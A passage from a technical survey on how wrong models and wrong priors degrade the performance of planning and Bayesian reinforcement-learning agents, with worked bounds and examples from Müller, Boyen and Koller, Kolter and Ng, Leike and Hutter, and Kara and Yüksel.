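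Each of Müller's distances is defined by a class of test functions. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the averages of any one function in the class. Indicators of events give TV, and functions with slope at most 1 give the Wasserstein distance, which Müller calls the Kantorovich metric. For any function f, the averages under the two distributions differ by at most the distance times a scale factor, which is the range of f for TV and the steepest slope of f for the Wasserstein distance.

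This leads to the same recursion as before. At each step, the new error is the distance between the two kernels times the scale factor of the value function. The simulation lemma instead uses the value function's range, which can be as large as the number of steps left. The Wasserstein version is much better when the value function has a large range but a gentle slope.

Müller's first application is a shop that orders stock against random demand. It pays a fixed cost for each order, plus a cost for each unit left over or short. Let c be the larger of the two unit costs. With n periods left and no discounting, the slope of the optimal cost is at most cn, and the optimal costs under two demand distributions differ by at most cn(n + 1)/2 times their Wasserstein distance. The second bound again grows with the square of the horizon. Neither bound depends on the fixed ordering cost.

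Müller's theorem compares the optimal costs under the two models, but it doesn't cover the performance of the policy planned from the wrong model. The derivation of the simulation lemma also works with the model's value V̂ in the first sum and the true kernel T in the second. Only the model's optimal value then needs a bounded slope, so the loss is again at most twice the bound. Suppose that demand is always 10 units, the shop's model predicts 10.1, and c is 1. Over ten periods, the bound on the loss is 2 × 55 × 0.1 = 11. If both unit costs are 1 and ordering is free, the shop actually loses about 1, because it carries 0.1 of a unit too much in each period. The bound is loose, but a bound based on TV would be the same even if the forecast were off by thousands, because the TV between the two demand distributions is 1 in both cases.

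In the second application, the bound grows linearly with n instead of quadratically. A searcher pays to see offers one at a time and can stop at any point and take the best one so far. Raising the best offer in hand by 1 raises the value of the search by at most 1, however many offers remain, so an error about the next offer adds no more to the bound when the search has longer to run. Without discounting, the bound is n times a distance that Müller takes from insurance mathematics. To compute it, take the expected amount by which an offer exceeds a fixed threshold under each of the two offer distributions, and find the largest difference over all thresholds. Müller also mentions a companion paper on the Bayesian version, where the searcher doesn't know the offer distribution and the value depends on the parameters of the prior.

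These results require some form of smoothness. *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) studies models that converge to the true model only weakly, meaning that the averages of continuous functions converge. It gives counterexamples in which weak convergence is not enough for robust performance, and conditions on the system under which it is.

### Errors in tracking a hidden state

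The results so far assume that the agent sees the state. If the state is hidden, the agent keeps a belief about it, and errors in that belief could build up over time even when the model is right. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, studied a common source of such errors. A system with many variables has too many states for the agent to maintain an exact belief, so it replaces its belief with a simpler one after each update. Each replacement adds some error, and the next update starts from the simplified belief.

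Boyen and Koller showed that randomness in the system's transitions shrinks earlier errors in the belief. Let m, the minimal mixing rate, be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states. For a machine that switches between two states with probability 0.1 per step, these distributions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so m = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. They proved that one step of the dynamics multiplies the KL divergence between the true belief and the approximate one by at most 1 − m.

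The proof splits each step into two stages. In the first, the system moves with probability m to a special state that is the same for both beliefs, and otherwise stays where it is. This multiplies the KL divergence by exactly 1 − m. The second stage is an ordinary random transition, which can't increase the divergence.

Conditioning both beliefs on the same observation doesn't increase the divergence either, on average over the possible observations. If each simplification adds at most ε, the expected error is therefore at most

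ε + (1 − m)ε + (1 − m)²ε + … = ε/m,

however long the agent runs. For the two-state machine with ε = 0.01, the expected KL divergence never exceeds 0.05. After an unlikely run of observations the error can be much larger for a while, but the same contraction then shrinks it.

The bound ε/m is weak when m is small. Boyen and Koller consider N independent two-state components, each switching with probability p, and find that m for the whole system is at most (4p)^{N/2}. With 20 components and p = 0.1, that is about 0.0001, and ε/m is about 100. A simplified belief that matches the structure of the system can avoid this problem. If the components are independent and the approximate belief treats them as independent, the rate for the whole system is that of its slowest component, again 0.2, whatever correlations the true belief contains. If the components interact, the rate is (m/r)^q, where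 each component depends on at most r others and influences at most q. In tests on models of a water purification plant and of freeway traffic, tracking was much faster with little loss of accuracy.

Like the filter stability theorem, this one does not help an agent with a wrong prior over MDPs, because the identity of the true MDP is fixed and so has a mixing rate of zero.

Even when the belief error stays small, the resulting bound on lost reward is loose. Suppose the agent knows the best action for every belief but acts on a belief within τ of the true one in TV. With k steps left, it misjudges the value of each action by at most kτ, so its choice at that step loses at most 2kτ. Over H steps this adds up to H(H + 1)τ. For the two-state machine, Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence of 0.05 into a τ of at most 0.16, and the bound for ten steps is about 17, more than the total reward.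 To guarantee a loss below 1, each simplification would have to add no more than about 0.00003 to the divergence. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (McAllester and Singh, 1999) built a planning algorithm on Boyen and Koller's method, but the general guarantee remains weak because it assumes that every belief error harms the decision as much as possible.

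### When observations correct the belief

*The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2007) allows the model to be wrong, whereas Boyen and Koller assume it is correct. It also relies on the sensors instead of the system's dynamics, and an engineer can usually improve sensors more easily than dynamics.

The value of observation is the largest number v such that any two beliefs a distance d apart predict observation distributions at least vd apart. It is 1 if every observation reveals the state and 0 if two different beliefs predict the same observations. A sensor that shows the true state with probability 0.9, and otherwise a random one, has v = 0.9. In the example with worlds G and B, v is 0 for as long as the agent plays safe.

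An agent with a wrong model can become certain of the wrong state, as the agent in world G did when it took an unlucky failure as proof of B. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore change the update. After each ordinary Bayesian step, the agent mixes the uniform distribution into its belief with a small weight u. This keeps the probability of each of the N states at or above u/N.

Let Z_t be the expected KL divergence between the true belief and the agent's belief. Their main theorem is

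Z_{t+1} ≤ Z_t + e − aZ_t²,

with e = e_T + u ln N + 3v√e_O and a = v²/(2 ln²(N/u)). Here e_T and e_O are the KL errors of the transition model and the observation model. Each step adds at most e, and the next observation removes at least aZ². The two balance at Z = √(e/a), so an agent that starts with a good belief stays below that level, and one that starts with a bad belief eventually comes close to it.

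The constants are large. With ten states, v = 0.9, a perfect sensor model and a transition error of 0.0001 per step, the best-known choice in the paper, u = e_T/ln N, gives a limit of about 0.27, more than 2,000 times the error of a single step. Sensor errors raise the limit more than transition errors do, because e contains √e_O. A sensor error of 0.0001 adds 0.027 to e, whereas the transition error and the mixing together add only 0.0002. Boyen and Koller's limit is proportional to the error per step, while this one shrinks with the square root of e, so halving the transition error lowers it by only about 30%.

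Even-Dar and colleagues distinguish tracking from planning, since an action that is best on average over a belief may have a disastrous result in one of the states. They leave open whether the value of observation can give guarantees for an agent that also has to act.

### Wrong models of partially observed systems

One can bound the planning loss without tracking the belief error. In *Sensitivity Analysis of POMDP Value Functions*, Ross, Izadi and colleagues (2009) asked how much noise in a POMDP's parameters an agent can tolerate and still act nearly optimally, a question that earlier work had mostly asked about fully observed MDPs. They considered two types of parameter perturbation.

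The simulation lemma extends to this setting. Whatever beliefs the agent computes, its final policy is a fixed rule from histories to actions, so the hidden state and the history so far can be treated together as the state of a larger system. If the transition probabilities are within δ_T of the truth and the observation probabilities within δ_O, the joint distribution of the next state and observation is within δ_T + δ_O of the truth. The same recursion then applies, and the planned policy loses at most H(H − 1)(δ_T + δ_O). With both errors at 0.01 and ten steps, the bound is 1.8.

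This bound stays the same even if the agent's belief drifts far from the correct one during those ten steps. The argument requires the agent to plan exactly for its wrong model, so it doesn't cover an agent that simplifies its belief at every step. The bound also keeps growing with the horizon, while the tracking bounds don't. A prior over many MDPs with wrong kernels is also a POMDP with a wrong model, and later work treats that case separately.

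### Planning less far ahead

If the loss from a wrong model grows with the square of the horizon, an agent might do better to plan over a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate it. Jiang and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2015, and a simple version follows from the simulation lemma.

Suppose rewards count with discount factor γ*, but the agent plans with a smaller γ. Write h* = 1/(1 − γ*) and h = 1/(1 − γ) for the two horizons. Changing the discount factor changes the value of any policy by at most h* − h. Adding the loss from the wrong model at horizon h gives

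loss ≤ (h* − h) + 2δh(h − 1).

As h grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The sum is smallest at h = 1/(4δ) + 1/2, if that value is below h*. With h* = 10 and δ = 0.05, the best h is 5.5, and the bound falls from 9 to about 7. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives 25.5, so the agent should use its full horizon.

Planning with a discount factor γ below the true γ* can reduce the actual loss as well as the bound on it, though a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller loss. Suppose an agent with γ* = 0.9 chooses once between a steady reward of 0.5 per step forever, worth 5, and an investment that yields nothing at the first step and then, with probability q, 1 per step forever. The investment is worth 9q. The true q is 0.5, but the agent's model uses 0.6, so an agent planning with γ = 0.9 invests and loses 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. An agent planning with γ = 0.7 values the investment at 1.4 and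 the steady reward at 1.67, so it takes the steady reward and loses nothing. If the true q is 0.6, however, the second agent makes the same choice and loses 0.4, even though its model is correct.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, give a recent form of the bound that takes the structure of the MDP into account. They set γ* high enough that raising it further would not change the optimal policy. In terms of TV, their bound on the loss is

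κ · (γ* − γ)/(1 − γ*) · [f(d₁) + f(d₂)] + ε̂ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ*), where f(d) = d/(1 − γ*(1 − d)).

Here κ is the largest difference in optimal value between two states at discount factor γ, and ε̂ is the loss from the wrong model when rewards are also discounted by γ. The distances d₁ and d₂ measure how much the next state changes when the policy changes, from the optimal policy at γ* to the one at γ for d₁, and from the optimal policy at γ to the one planned from the wrong model for d₂. If actions don't affect the next state, both distances are zero and the agent loses nothing by looking only one step ahead. Lefebvre and Durand give recommender systems as an example, provided today's recommendation doesn't affect what happens after later ones.

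The bound can still be far from the actual loss. For the investment with q = 0.6, a correct model and γ = 0.7, the bound is 6.7 and the actual loss is 0.4. Lefebvre and Durand show that their bound is tighter than the 2015 one when ε̂ is small enough, and they extend κ and the distances to POMDPs by computing them over summaries of the agent's history. Their results favor short horizons, especially under partial observability. The bound depends on the true MDP, so an agent can't compute it. Lefebvre and Durand therefore offer it as a guide for choosing a discount factor by rule of thumb.

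## 2009 to 2016: bad priors in Bayesian reinforcement learning

Unlike an agent that plans from one fixed model, a Bayesian agent can correct its errors by acting, but a bad prior can make it explore too little to do so. From 2009, researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from reward, proved several guarantees for Bayesian agents. What each guarantee means depends on what it compares the agent with.

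### A guarantee relative to the agent's own belief

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proposed the Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), a substitute for exact Bayes-optimal planning that takes less computation. The agent holds its belief fixed while it plans and adds a bonus of β/(1 + n) to the reward of each action in each state. Here n is the number of times it has taken that action in that state, plus the imaginary counts for that pair in its Dirichlet prior.

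The form of the bonus comes from how fast a Dirichlet belief can change. One new observation moves the predicted next-state distribution by at most 1/(1 + n) in TV. An agent with H steps left can make at most H such updates, and each can change the value of its plan by at most H times the shift. The benefit of learning is therefore of order H²/(1 + n), and with β = 2H² the bonus always covers it. The planner then overrates its prospects relative to the Bayes-optimal policy, and the excess fades as counts accumulate. Kolter and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of Bayes-optimal at all but about

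|S||A|H⁶/ε² · ln(|S||A|/δ)

steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

Both values in this comparison are computed from the agent's current belief, so if the prior is wrong, they are both wrong in the same way. The agent in world G that gives G a probability of 0.08 and never tries the new action is exactly Bayes-optimal by this standard, even though it loses half the available reward. In the proof, the agent can stop updating its belief about an action once n exceeds 4H³/ε, which is 864 for H = 6 and ε = 1. An agent whose prior already contains 900 imaginary counts for every action therefore never learns anything, and the theorem still holds.

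### Bonuses that shrink too fast

Kolter and Ng also showed that BEB can fail to become near-optimal in the true MDP. They proved that for any bonus of at most β/n^q with q above 1/2, there is an MDP in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent falls short of the optimum by more than a fixed amount at an unlimited number of steps.

The proof uses two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and the agent doesn't know this probability. The other gives a known reward slightly below 3/4. After n tries of the first action, its average reward typically differs from 3/4 by an amount of order 1/√n. A bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n eventually becomes smaller than this difference, so a moderately unlucky run leaves the estimate plus the bonus below the known reward. The agent then switches to the known action and never switches back, because it learns nothing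 more about the better one.

For a bonus of β/n, the construction needs 64β²/3 tries, and the known action's reward is 3/(64β) lower than the better one's. With β = 2.5, that is about 133 tries and a permanent loss of 0.019 per step. With β = 2H² and H = 6, the loss is only 0.00065 per step. Kolter and Ng describe the setting as fairly extreme and the loss as relatively small even in the worst case. They add that the Bayes-optimal policy has the same defect, because an agent that maximizes reward over a finite horizon has no reason to explore when exploring would not increase its reward within that horizon.

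An earlier algorithm, MBIE-EB, uses a bonus of β/√n, which shrinks no faster than the noise. With high probability, it acts near-optimally in the true MDP at all but a polynomial number of steps, but it explores far more.

Bad luck causes the failure in this proof, but a strong wrong prior can do the same damage because its imaginary counts are included in n. Kolter and Ng tested this on a small chain of five states. BEB did well with tiny priors but worse with a uniform prior of 25 imaginary counts per action. At β = 2.5, the best value they found, those counts cut the initial bonus from 2.5 to about 0.1. The counts also give the agent a poor model, so it has less reason to explore when it most needs to.

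### The 2013 simulations

Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013), in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, ran a larger test on the same kind of chain. One action moves the agent forward one state, or keeps it at the fifth state for a reward of 1. The other returns it to the first state for a reward of 0.2. The agent performs the opposite of its chosen action with probability 0.2. Always choosing to move forward is best and earns about 368 over 1,000 steps, but an agent that explores too little settles for the small reward at the start.

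Kawaguchi and Araya-López compared five algorithms, averaging each one's results over 100,000 runs. BEB and MBIE-EB add the bonuses described above. VBRB, introduced by Sorg, Singh and Lewis in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012), makes the bonus proportional to the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the transition probabilities. The other two change the model instead of the reward. BOLT, introduced in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012), plans as if the agent had already seen a fixed number of extra transitions to whichever next state is best for it. Their own algorithm, POT, adjusts that number for each transition, adding fewer when the agent believes the transition is unlikely.

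With almost no prior knowledge (0.02 imaginary counts for each possible transition) and the best parameter setting for each algorithm, the total rewards were:

| Algorithm | Optimism comes from | Average total | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| POT | extra favorable transitions, number adjusted | 347.5 | 309.8 |
| BOLT | extra favorable transitions, fixed number | 345.7 | 306.8 |
| BEB | bonus shrinking like 1/n | 342.3 | 302.0 |
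| MBIE-EB | bonus shrinking like 1/√n | 336.5 | 298.6 |
| VBRB | bonus from the spread of the belief | 326.4 | 278.6 |

The standard errors on the averages are about 0.1, so the order is not due to chance. Kawaguchi and Araya-López then gave the agents a uniform prior of increasing strength. This prior is misleading because each action in the chain has at most two possible results, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the prior spreads its weight evenly over all five states. The ranking reversed, so that VBRB did best and POT did worst.

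The bonus formulas explain part of the reversal. Raising the uniform prior from 0.1 to 25 counts per action divides BEB's initial bonus by about 24. The same change divides VBRB's bonus by only about 5, because the standard deviation of a Dirichlet belief shrinks as 1/√(1 + n). VBRB therefore keeps more of its exploration bonus, which lowers reward under a reasonable prior but helps under a misleading one. POT also uses the current belief to set its level of optimism, so a wrong belief affects it twice.

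This evidence comes from one small problem that favors heavy exploration. Nothing in the chain does lasting harm, and Kawaguchi and Araya-López note that the chain does little to penalize an agent for exploring too much. VBRB's good result also has no theoretical guarantee. Sorg and colleagues prove that VBRB becomes near-optimal in the true MDP, but they assume that the true MDP is drawn from the agent's own prior.

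A test on one fixed MDP also can't estimate value loss, which is an average over the MDPs the agent might face. In *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015) criticized the common practice of choosing a few MDPs by hand and writing a prior to fit them. In their protocol, the agent prepares using a prior over MDPs and is scored on many MDPs drawn from a test distribution. They call the prior "accurate" if it is the same as the test distribution and "inaccurate" if it differs. The score is the agent's expected discounted reward under the test distribution, so the value loss is the Bayes-optimal score minus the agent's score.

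### A bound from the ratio of the priors

In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues wrote that Bayes-adaptive MDPs have "no performance guarantees when planning with wrong models". But when the models are right and only the prior is wrong, a performance guarantee has a two-line proof.

Let P be the true prior and Q the agent's, and let Reg(π; θ) be the regret of policy π in world θ. Regret is never negative, because no policy can beat an agent that knows θ. Suppose P(θ) ≤ C · Q(θ) for every world. Then each term of the sum on the left below is at most C times the matching term on the right:

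Σ_θ P(θ) · Reg(π; θ) ≤ C · Σ_θ Q(θ) · Reg(π; θ).

The Bayes regret under the true prior P is therefore at most C times the Bayes regret under the agent's prior Q. Russo and Van Roy (2013) state this for bandit problems in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. They require P to be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and C is the largest ratio of P's density to Q's, ignoring events that have probability zero under Q. The argument doesn't depend on the structure of the problem, so it also holds for MDPs.

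Like any regret bound, this one also bounds value loss. The Bayes-optimal policy for Q has the lowest Bayes regret under Q of any policy, so a regret bound for another algorithm also applies to the Bayes-optimal agent if it holds under every prior. Multiplying that bound by C extends it to a wrong prior. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves such a bound for posterior sampling, whose Bayes regret over many episodes in the same unknown MDP grows at the best possible rate under any joint prior over transitions and rewards.

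In the ten-step example, suppose world G is true and the agent gives it probability 0.08. The true prior gives G probability 1, so C = 1/0.08 = 12.5. The agent never tries the new action, so it loses 5 in G and nothing in B, and its Bayes regret under its own prior is 0.08 × 5 = 0.4. The bound is 12.5 × 0.4 = 5, which equals the agent's actual loss because all of the regret comes from G, the one world whose probability the agent understates.

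The bound also covers longer horizons. An agent that tries at once has regret 0 in G and 0.5 in B, so its Bayes regret under this prior is 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46 for any H. The Bayes-optimal agent does at least as well under its own prior, so its loss in world G is at most 0.46/0.08 = 5.75 for any H. This is a precise version of the grain-of-truth argument. If some policy has bounded regret under the agent's prior, any positive weight on the truth keeps the total loss bounded, and the loss per step goes to zero as the horizon grows.

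The density-ratio bound is a weak bound on value loss when the prior is nearly right. With a true probability of 0.12 for G, C is 0.12/0.08 = 1.5, and the bound is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. This equals the agent's Bayes regret, but the agent's value loss is only 0.16. If the two priors are identical, C is 1 and the value loss is zero, but the bound still equals the Bayes regret that comes from not knowing the world.

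C can also be infinite for two priors that look alike. Suppose the true distribution of an unknown probability x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent's prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving the density 6x(1 − x). The TV between them is only 0.19, but the ratio of the true density to the agent's grows without limit near 0 and 1. If the agent's prior is the uniform one and the true density is 6x(1 − x), C is 1.5. A prior that is too spread out is therefore much safer than one that is too concentrated.

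### The regret of posterior sampling

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, asked how the regret of posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, depends on the probability p that the prior gives to the true world. They answered the question for the simplest bandit, with two actions and two candidate worlds. Over T steps, the regret in the true world is at most of order

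√(T/p) when p is small, and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1.

They also constructed problems where the regret is at least of this order. For T = 10,000, the first expression is 1,000 when p = 0.01, and the second is 10 when p = 0.99.

A rough calculation gives the first rate. Suppose one action has an average reward of 1/2 in both worlds, while the other's is Δ higher in the true world and Δ lower in the false one. The agent can learn which world it is in only from the second action. It takes that action when it draws the true world from its posterior, which at first happens in a fraction p of steps. It needs about 1/Δ² tries to tell the worlds apart, and so about 1/(pΔ²) steps. Each step spent on the worse action loses Δ, so the total loss is about 1/(pΔ), though it can't exceed ΔT. The loss is greatest when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = 1/√(pT), where both are √(T/p).

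The hardest case for a good prior is one where the familiar action is better and only the other action is informative. The agent takes the informative action in a fraction 1 − p of steps. If Δ is about 1/√((1 − p)T), it can't tell the worlds apart in time. It loses Δ on each of about (1 − p)T steps, for a total loss of about √((1 − p)T).

The upper bounds require that no single observation favors one world over the other by more than a factor s. Their proof uses the fact that if p_t is the posterior probability of the true world, then 1/p_t is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. This follows from the same cancellation as in the proof of the merging theorem, because 1/p_t is proportional to the inverse of the likelihood ratio used there, and the average is now taken under the truth. The posterior probability of the truth therefore has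 at most a q/p chance of ever falling from p to a lower level q. An agent that starts at 0.08 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 0.008. So when the set of models is correct, evidence seldom lowers the probability of the truth by a large factor, whatever the agent does. The greater danger is that the agent gets no evidence, like the one that plays safe and stays at 0.08.

Posterior sampling partly avoids that danger, because it takes an action whenever it draws a world in which that action is best. In world G with p = 0.08, it tries the new action with probability 0.08 at each step until it first does so. Its expected regret over ten steps is about 3.25, compared with 5 for the Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior. Posterior sampling does worse on average under the agent's own prior, with a Bayes regret of 0.52 compared with 0.4 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

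Liu and Li compare their bound with the one obtained from the density ratio. When one world is true, C is 1/p, so the regret is at most the Bayes regret divided by p. Russo and Van Roy's earlier bound on the Bayes regret then gives a regret bound of √(ln(1/p) · T/p) for small p. For two actions and two worlds, the density-ratio bound is therefore larger than Liu and Li's only by a factor of √ln(1/p), which is about 2.1 for p = 0.01.

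These results show how the loss scales but give little information about its actual size. The constant in the upper bound for a bad prior is 1,490s, which puts the bound far above the total reward when T = 10,000 and p = 0.01. The constant in the lower bound is about 0.004. For more than two worlds, Liu and Li left open whether the upper bound is of order √(T/p) or the weaker √T/p. They also derived their lower bounds without assuming anything about how the worlds relate to each other. If many similar worlds share the prior's weight, as with a uniform prior over payoffs, posterior sampling can do well even if the true world has a tiny prior probability, because evidence for one world is also evidence for similar ones.

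### Priors that contain the truth and prevent exploration

In all these examples, the agent can recover from a failed try by going back to the safe action. Grain-of-truth arguments depend on this ability to recover.

Suppose world B is replaced with a world D, in which the first use of the untried action yields 0, as does every later step, whatever the agent does. The agent gives G a probability of 0.4 and D a probability of 0.6. With k steps left, the expected total reward is 0.5k for playing safe and 0.4k for trying the action, so the agent never tries it. If G is true, the agent loses 0.5H, half of the total reward, even though it gave G a probability of 0.4. In the original example, a probability of 0.08 was enough for the agent to try the action once the horizon reached 12.

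The density-ratio bound still holds, but it now grows with the horizon. Playing safe has a Bayes regret of 0.4 × 0.5H = 0.2H under the agent's prior, and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.5H, which is again the exact loss. No policy does better under this prior, because an agent that avoids the risk loses reward in G and an agent that takes it loses reward in D. The result on posterior sampling over many episodes doesn't have this problem because each episode starts afresh, so a single mistake can't ruin more than one.

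Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such priors exist in great generality. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans Bayes-optimally from a prior giving positive probability to every computable environment. This prior therefore contains a grain of truth whenever the real environment is computable. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer.

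Their construction starts from any such prior ξ and any computable policy π, however bad. It adds an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives it reward 0 forever. The new "dogmatic" prior weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. Scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1. Departing from π yields 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same expected reward under both. As long as the agent expects more than ε from following π, doing so is its only optimal choice. With ε = 0.01, the agent follows π as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so.

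Leike and Hutter can then bring the agent's value as close as they like to the value of π, in every environment, by choosing ε small enough. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets every third bit right. The agent with the dogmatic prior also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. In a bandit problem, it can keep choosing the same action forever, as long as that action gives some reward.

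The agent's forecasts about its own policy still converge to the truth, as the results on merging suggest. Replacing ξ with the dogmatic prior at ε = 0.001 raises the bound on total prediction error over an unlimited future by only about ln(1,001) ≈ 6.9, but it can deprive the agent of almost all its reward. More generally, changing the universal machine changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant, and Leike and Hutter's result rules out any such theorem for AIXI's reward.

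The trick also works without the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter say that any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to actions is vulnerable if the prior can be reweighted freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version for classes that don't contain the mixture itself. It pairs each environment with a twin that punishes any departure from the policy π, and gives the twin far more weight, though every original environment keeps at least a fraction ε of its former probability.

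Leike and Hutter call the machines behind this prior unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose it. But they found no agreed test of naturalness that would exclude such machines. Requiring each machine to simulate a reference machine with a short program doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the reference machine. The smaller example is less artificial. Its agent is cautious because it thinks an untested action is probably fatal, and that belief doesn't require an unnatural machine.

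Simchowitz and colleagues describe a common view that a grain of truth is enough over a long horizon. That view therefore holds only if the agent can recover from its mistakes and keeps giving enough weight to the distant future. Leike and Hutter name a class where both conditions hold. In ergodic MDPs, where the agent can always get back to any state, a Bayes-optimal agent whose effective horizon grows without limit approaches the optimal value. A fixed discount factor breaks the second condition, as it did for the agent with γ = 0.9 and a belief of 0.08, which played safe forever.

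Another remedy is to add exploration that doesn't depend on expected reward. BayesExp, an algorithm by Tor Lattimore that Leike and Hutter discuss, explores enough for its average shortfall to go to zero in every computable environment, whatever its prior. The shortfall is relative to the best that is still possible from the agent's current situation. An agent that explores its way into world D and then earns 0 forever has no shortfall from then on, because no policy could earn more. To meet this standard, BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

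## 2018 to 2022: how loss grows with the error in the prior

The value loss isolates the effect of a wrong prior, unlike the guarantees of the previous decade, which compare a Bayesian agent with its own belief or with an agent that knows the true MDP. In *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel (2018) bounded this loss for control problems with a hidden state. Their bound applies directly to a wrong prior over MDPs, which is a wrong initial distribution for such a problem.

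### Loss in proportion to the error

Kara and Yüksel work with costs instead of rewards. Their controller knows the dynamics and the sensors, but plans from an initial distribution Q when the true one is P. Suppose each step costs between 0 and c, and later costs carry the discount factor γ. The controller's expected cost then exceeds the lowest attainable cost by at most

2‖P − Q‖ · c/(1 − γ).

Their norm is twice TV, so the bound is 4·TV·c/(1 − γ). This constant can be halved. The total discounted cost lies between 0 and c/(1 − γ), so its averages under two distributions differ by at most the length of that interval times TV. Using this in their proof gives a bound of 2·TV·c/(1 − γ).

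The finite-horizon form for an agent with a prior over MDPs takes a few lines. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let π be the policy planned from Q, and let π* be the best policy for P. The value loss splits into the same three brackets as in the discussion of forecasting:

loss = [V(π*; P) − V(π*; Q)] + [V(π*; Q) − V(π; Q)] + [V(π; Q) − V(π; P)].

The middle bracket is again never positive. A fixed policy's value is linear in the prior, so the first bracket equals Σ_θ (P(θ) − Q(θ)) · V(π*; θ). Each V(π*; θ) lies between 0 and H, so this sum is at most H·TV. The same argument bounds the last bracket, and therefore

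loss ≤ 2H·TV.

The merging theorems do not bound the first bracketed term. That term is small here because the agent models every world correctly, including the effects of actions it has not tried, and only the weights it assigns to the worlds are wrong.

No constant smaller than 2 works for every problem. Suppose an agent can open one of two doors and must then stay behind it for ten steps. One door gives a reward of 1 at each step, and the other gives nothing. The agent believes the reward is equally likely to be behind either door and opens the right-hand one, but the reward is behind the left-hand door with probability 0.6. The agent earns 4 on average, and would have earned 6 by opening the left-hand door. The total variation distance between the priors is 0.1, so the loss of 2 is exactly 2 × 10 × 0.1.

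### Unexpected histories and imperfect planners

The proof uses only expected total reward at the start, not posteriors, so the bound holds even when close priors lead to very different posteriors. Suppose the true prior over three worlds is (0.98, 0.019, 0.001) and the agent's is (0.98, 0.001, 0.019), a TV distance of 0.018. If the first observation rules out the first world, the correct posterior gives the second world a probability of 0.95, while the agent's gives it 0.05. The agent may then choose badly at every remaining step. But this happens in only 2% of environments, and the ten-step bound of 0.36 already covers the resulting loss.

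For a fixed policy, each prior gives a joint distribution over worlds and histories. Both joint distributions use the same probabilities for the history given the world, so the total variation distance (TV) between them equals the TV between the priors. The TV between the two posteriors, averaged over histories, is therefore at most twice the TV between the priors after any number of observations.

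The bound also covers histories that have probability zero under the agent's prior. The agent's policy is still optimal for Q whatever it does after such a history, because Q gives the history no weight. If the agent excludes a world whose true probability is 0.02, and its prior is otherwise as accurate as possible, it loses at most 2 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.4 on average over ten steps. The KL divergence and the density ratio are both infinite in this case.

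Exact planning is rarely feasible, so the agent's policy may fall short of the best one for its own prior by some amount η. The middle bracket is then at most η, and

loss ≤ 2H·TV + η.

For example, suppose a planner in the safe-or-untried problem holds its belief fixed while it plans. The agent believes world G has probability 0.3, but the true probability is 0.2. This planner tries the new action only if it believes G has probability above 1/2, so it plays safe. Under the agent's own belief, trying is worth 6.15 and playing safe is worth 5, so η = 1.15 and the bound is 2 + 1.15 = 3.15. The actual loss is 0.6. A designer can estimate η without knowing the true prior, because both values are calculated from the agent's own belief.

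### A population of environments or a single one

For the agent that believes 0.08 when the truth is 0.12, the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.8, and the true loss is 0.16. Most of the gap arises because the bound allows for two policies whose values each vary by the full 10 between worlds, in opposite directions. In the example, the value of trying varies by 5.5 and the value of playing safe doesn't vary, so the two outer brackets add up to 5.5 × 0.04 = 0.22. The middle bracket subtracts 0.06, the margin by which the agent prefers to play safe, leaving 0.16.

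The density-ratio bound from Russo and Van Roy's argument behaves quite differently:

| True probability of G | Agent's belief | Value loss | 2H·TV | Density-ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 5 | 18.4 | 5 |

The TV bound is better for a nearly correct prior because it goes to zero with the error. In the last row, G is the true world, and the TV bound is almost twice the total available reward. This always happens when one fixed MDP is the truth and the agent is far from sure of it. The true prior then puts all its weight on that MDP, so TV is 1 minus the probability the agent gives it, and the bound is below H only if that probability exceeds 1/2. If the agent's prior is continuous, every single MDP has probability zero and the bound is 2H.

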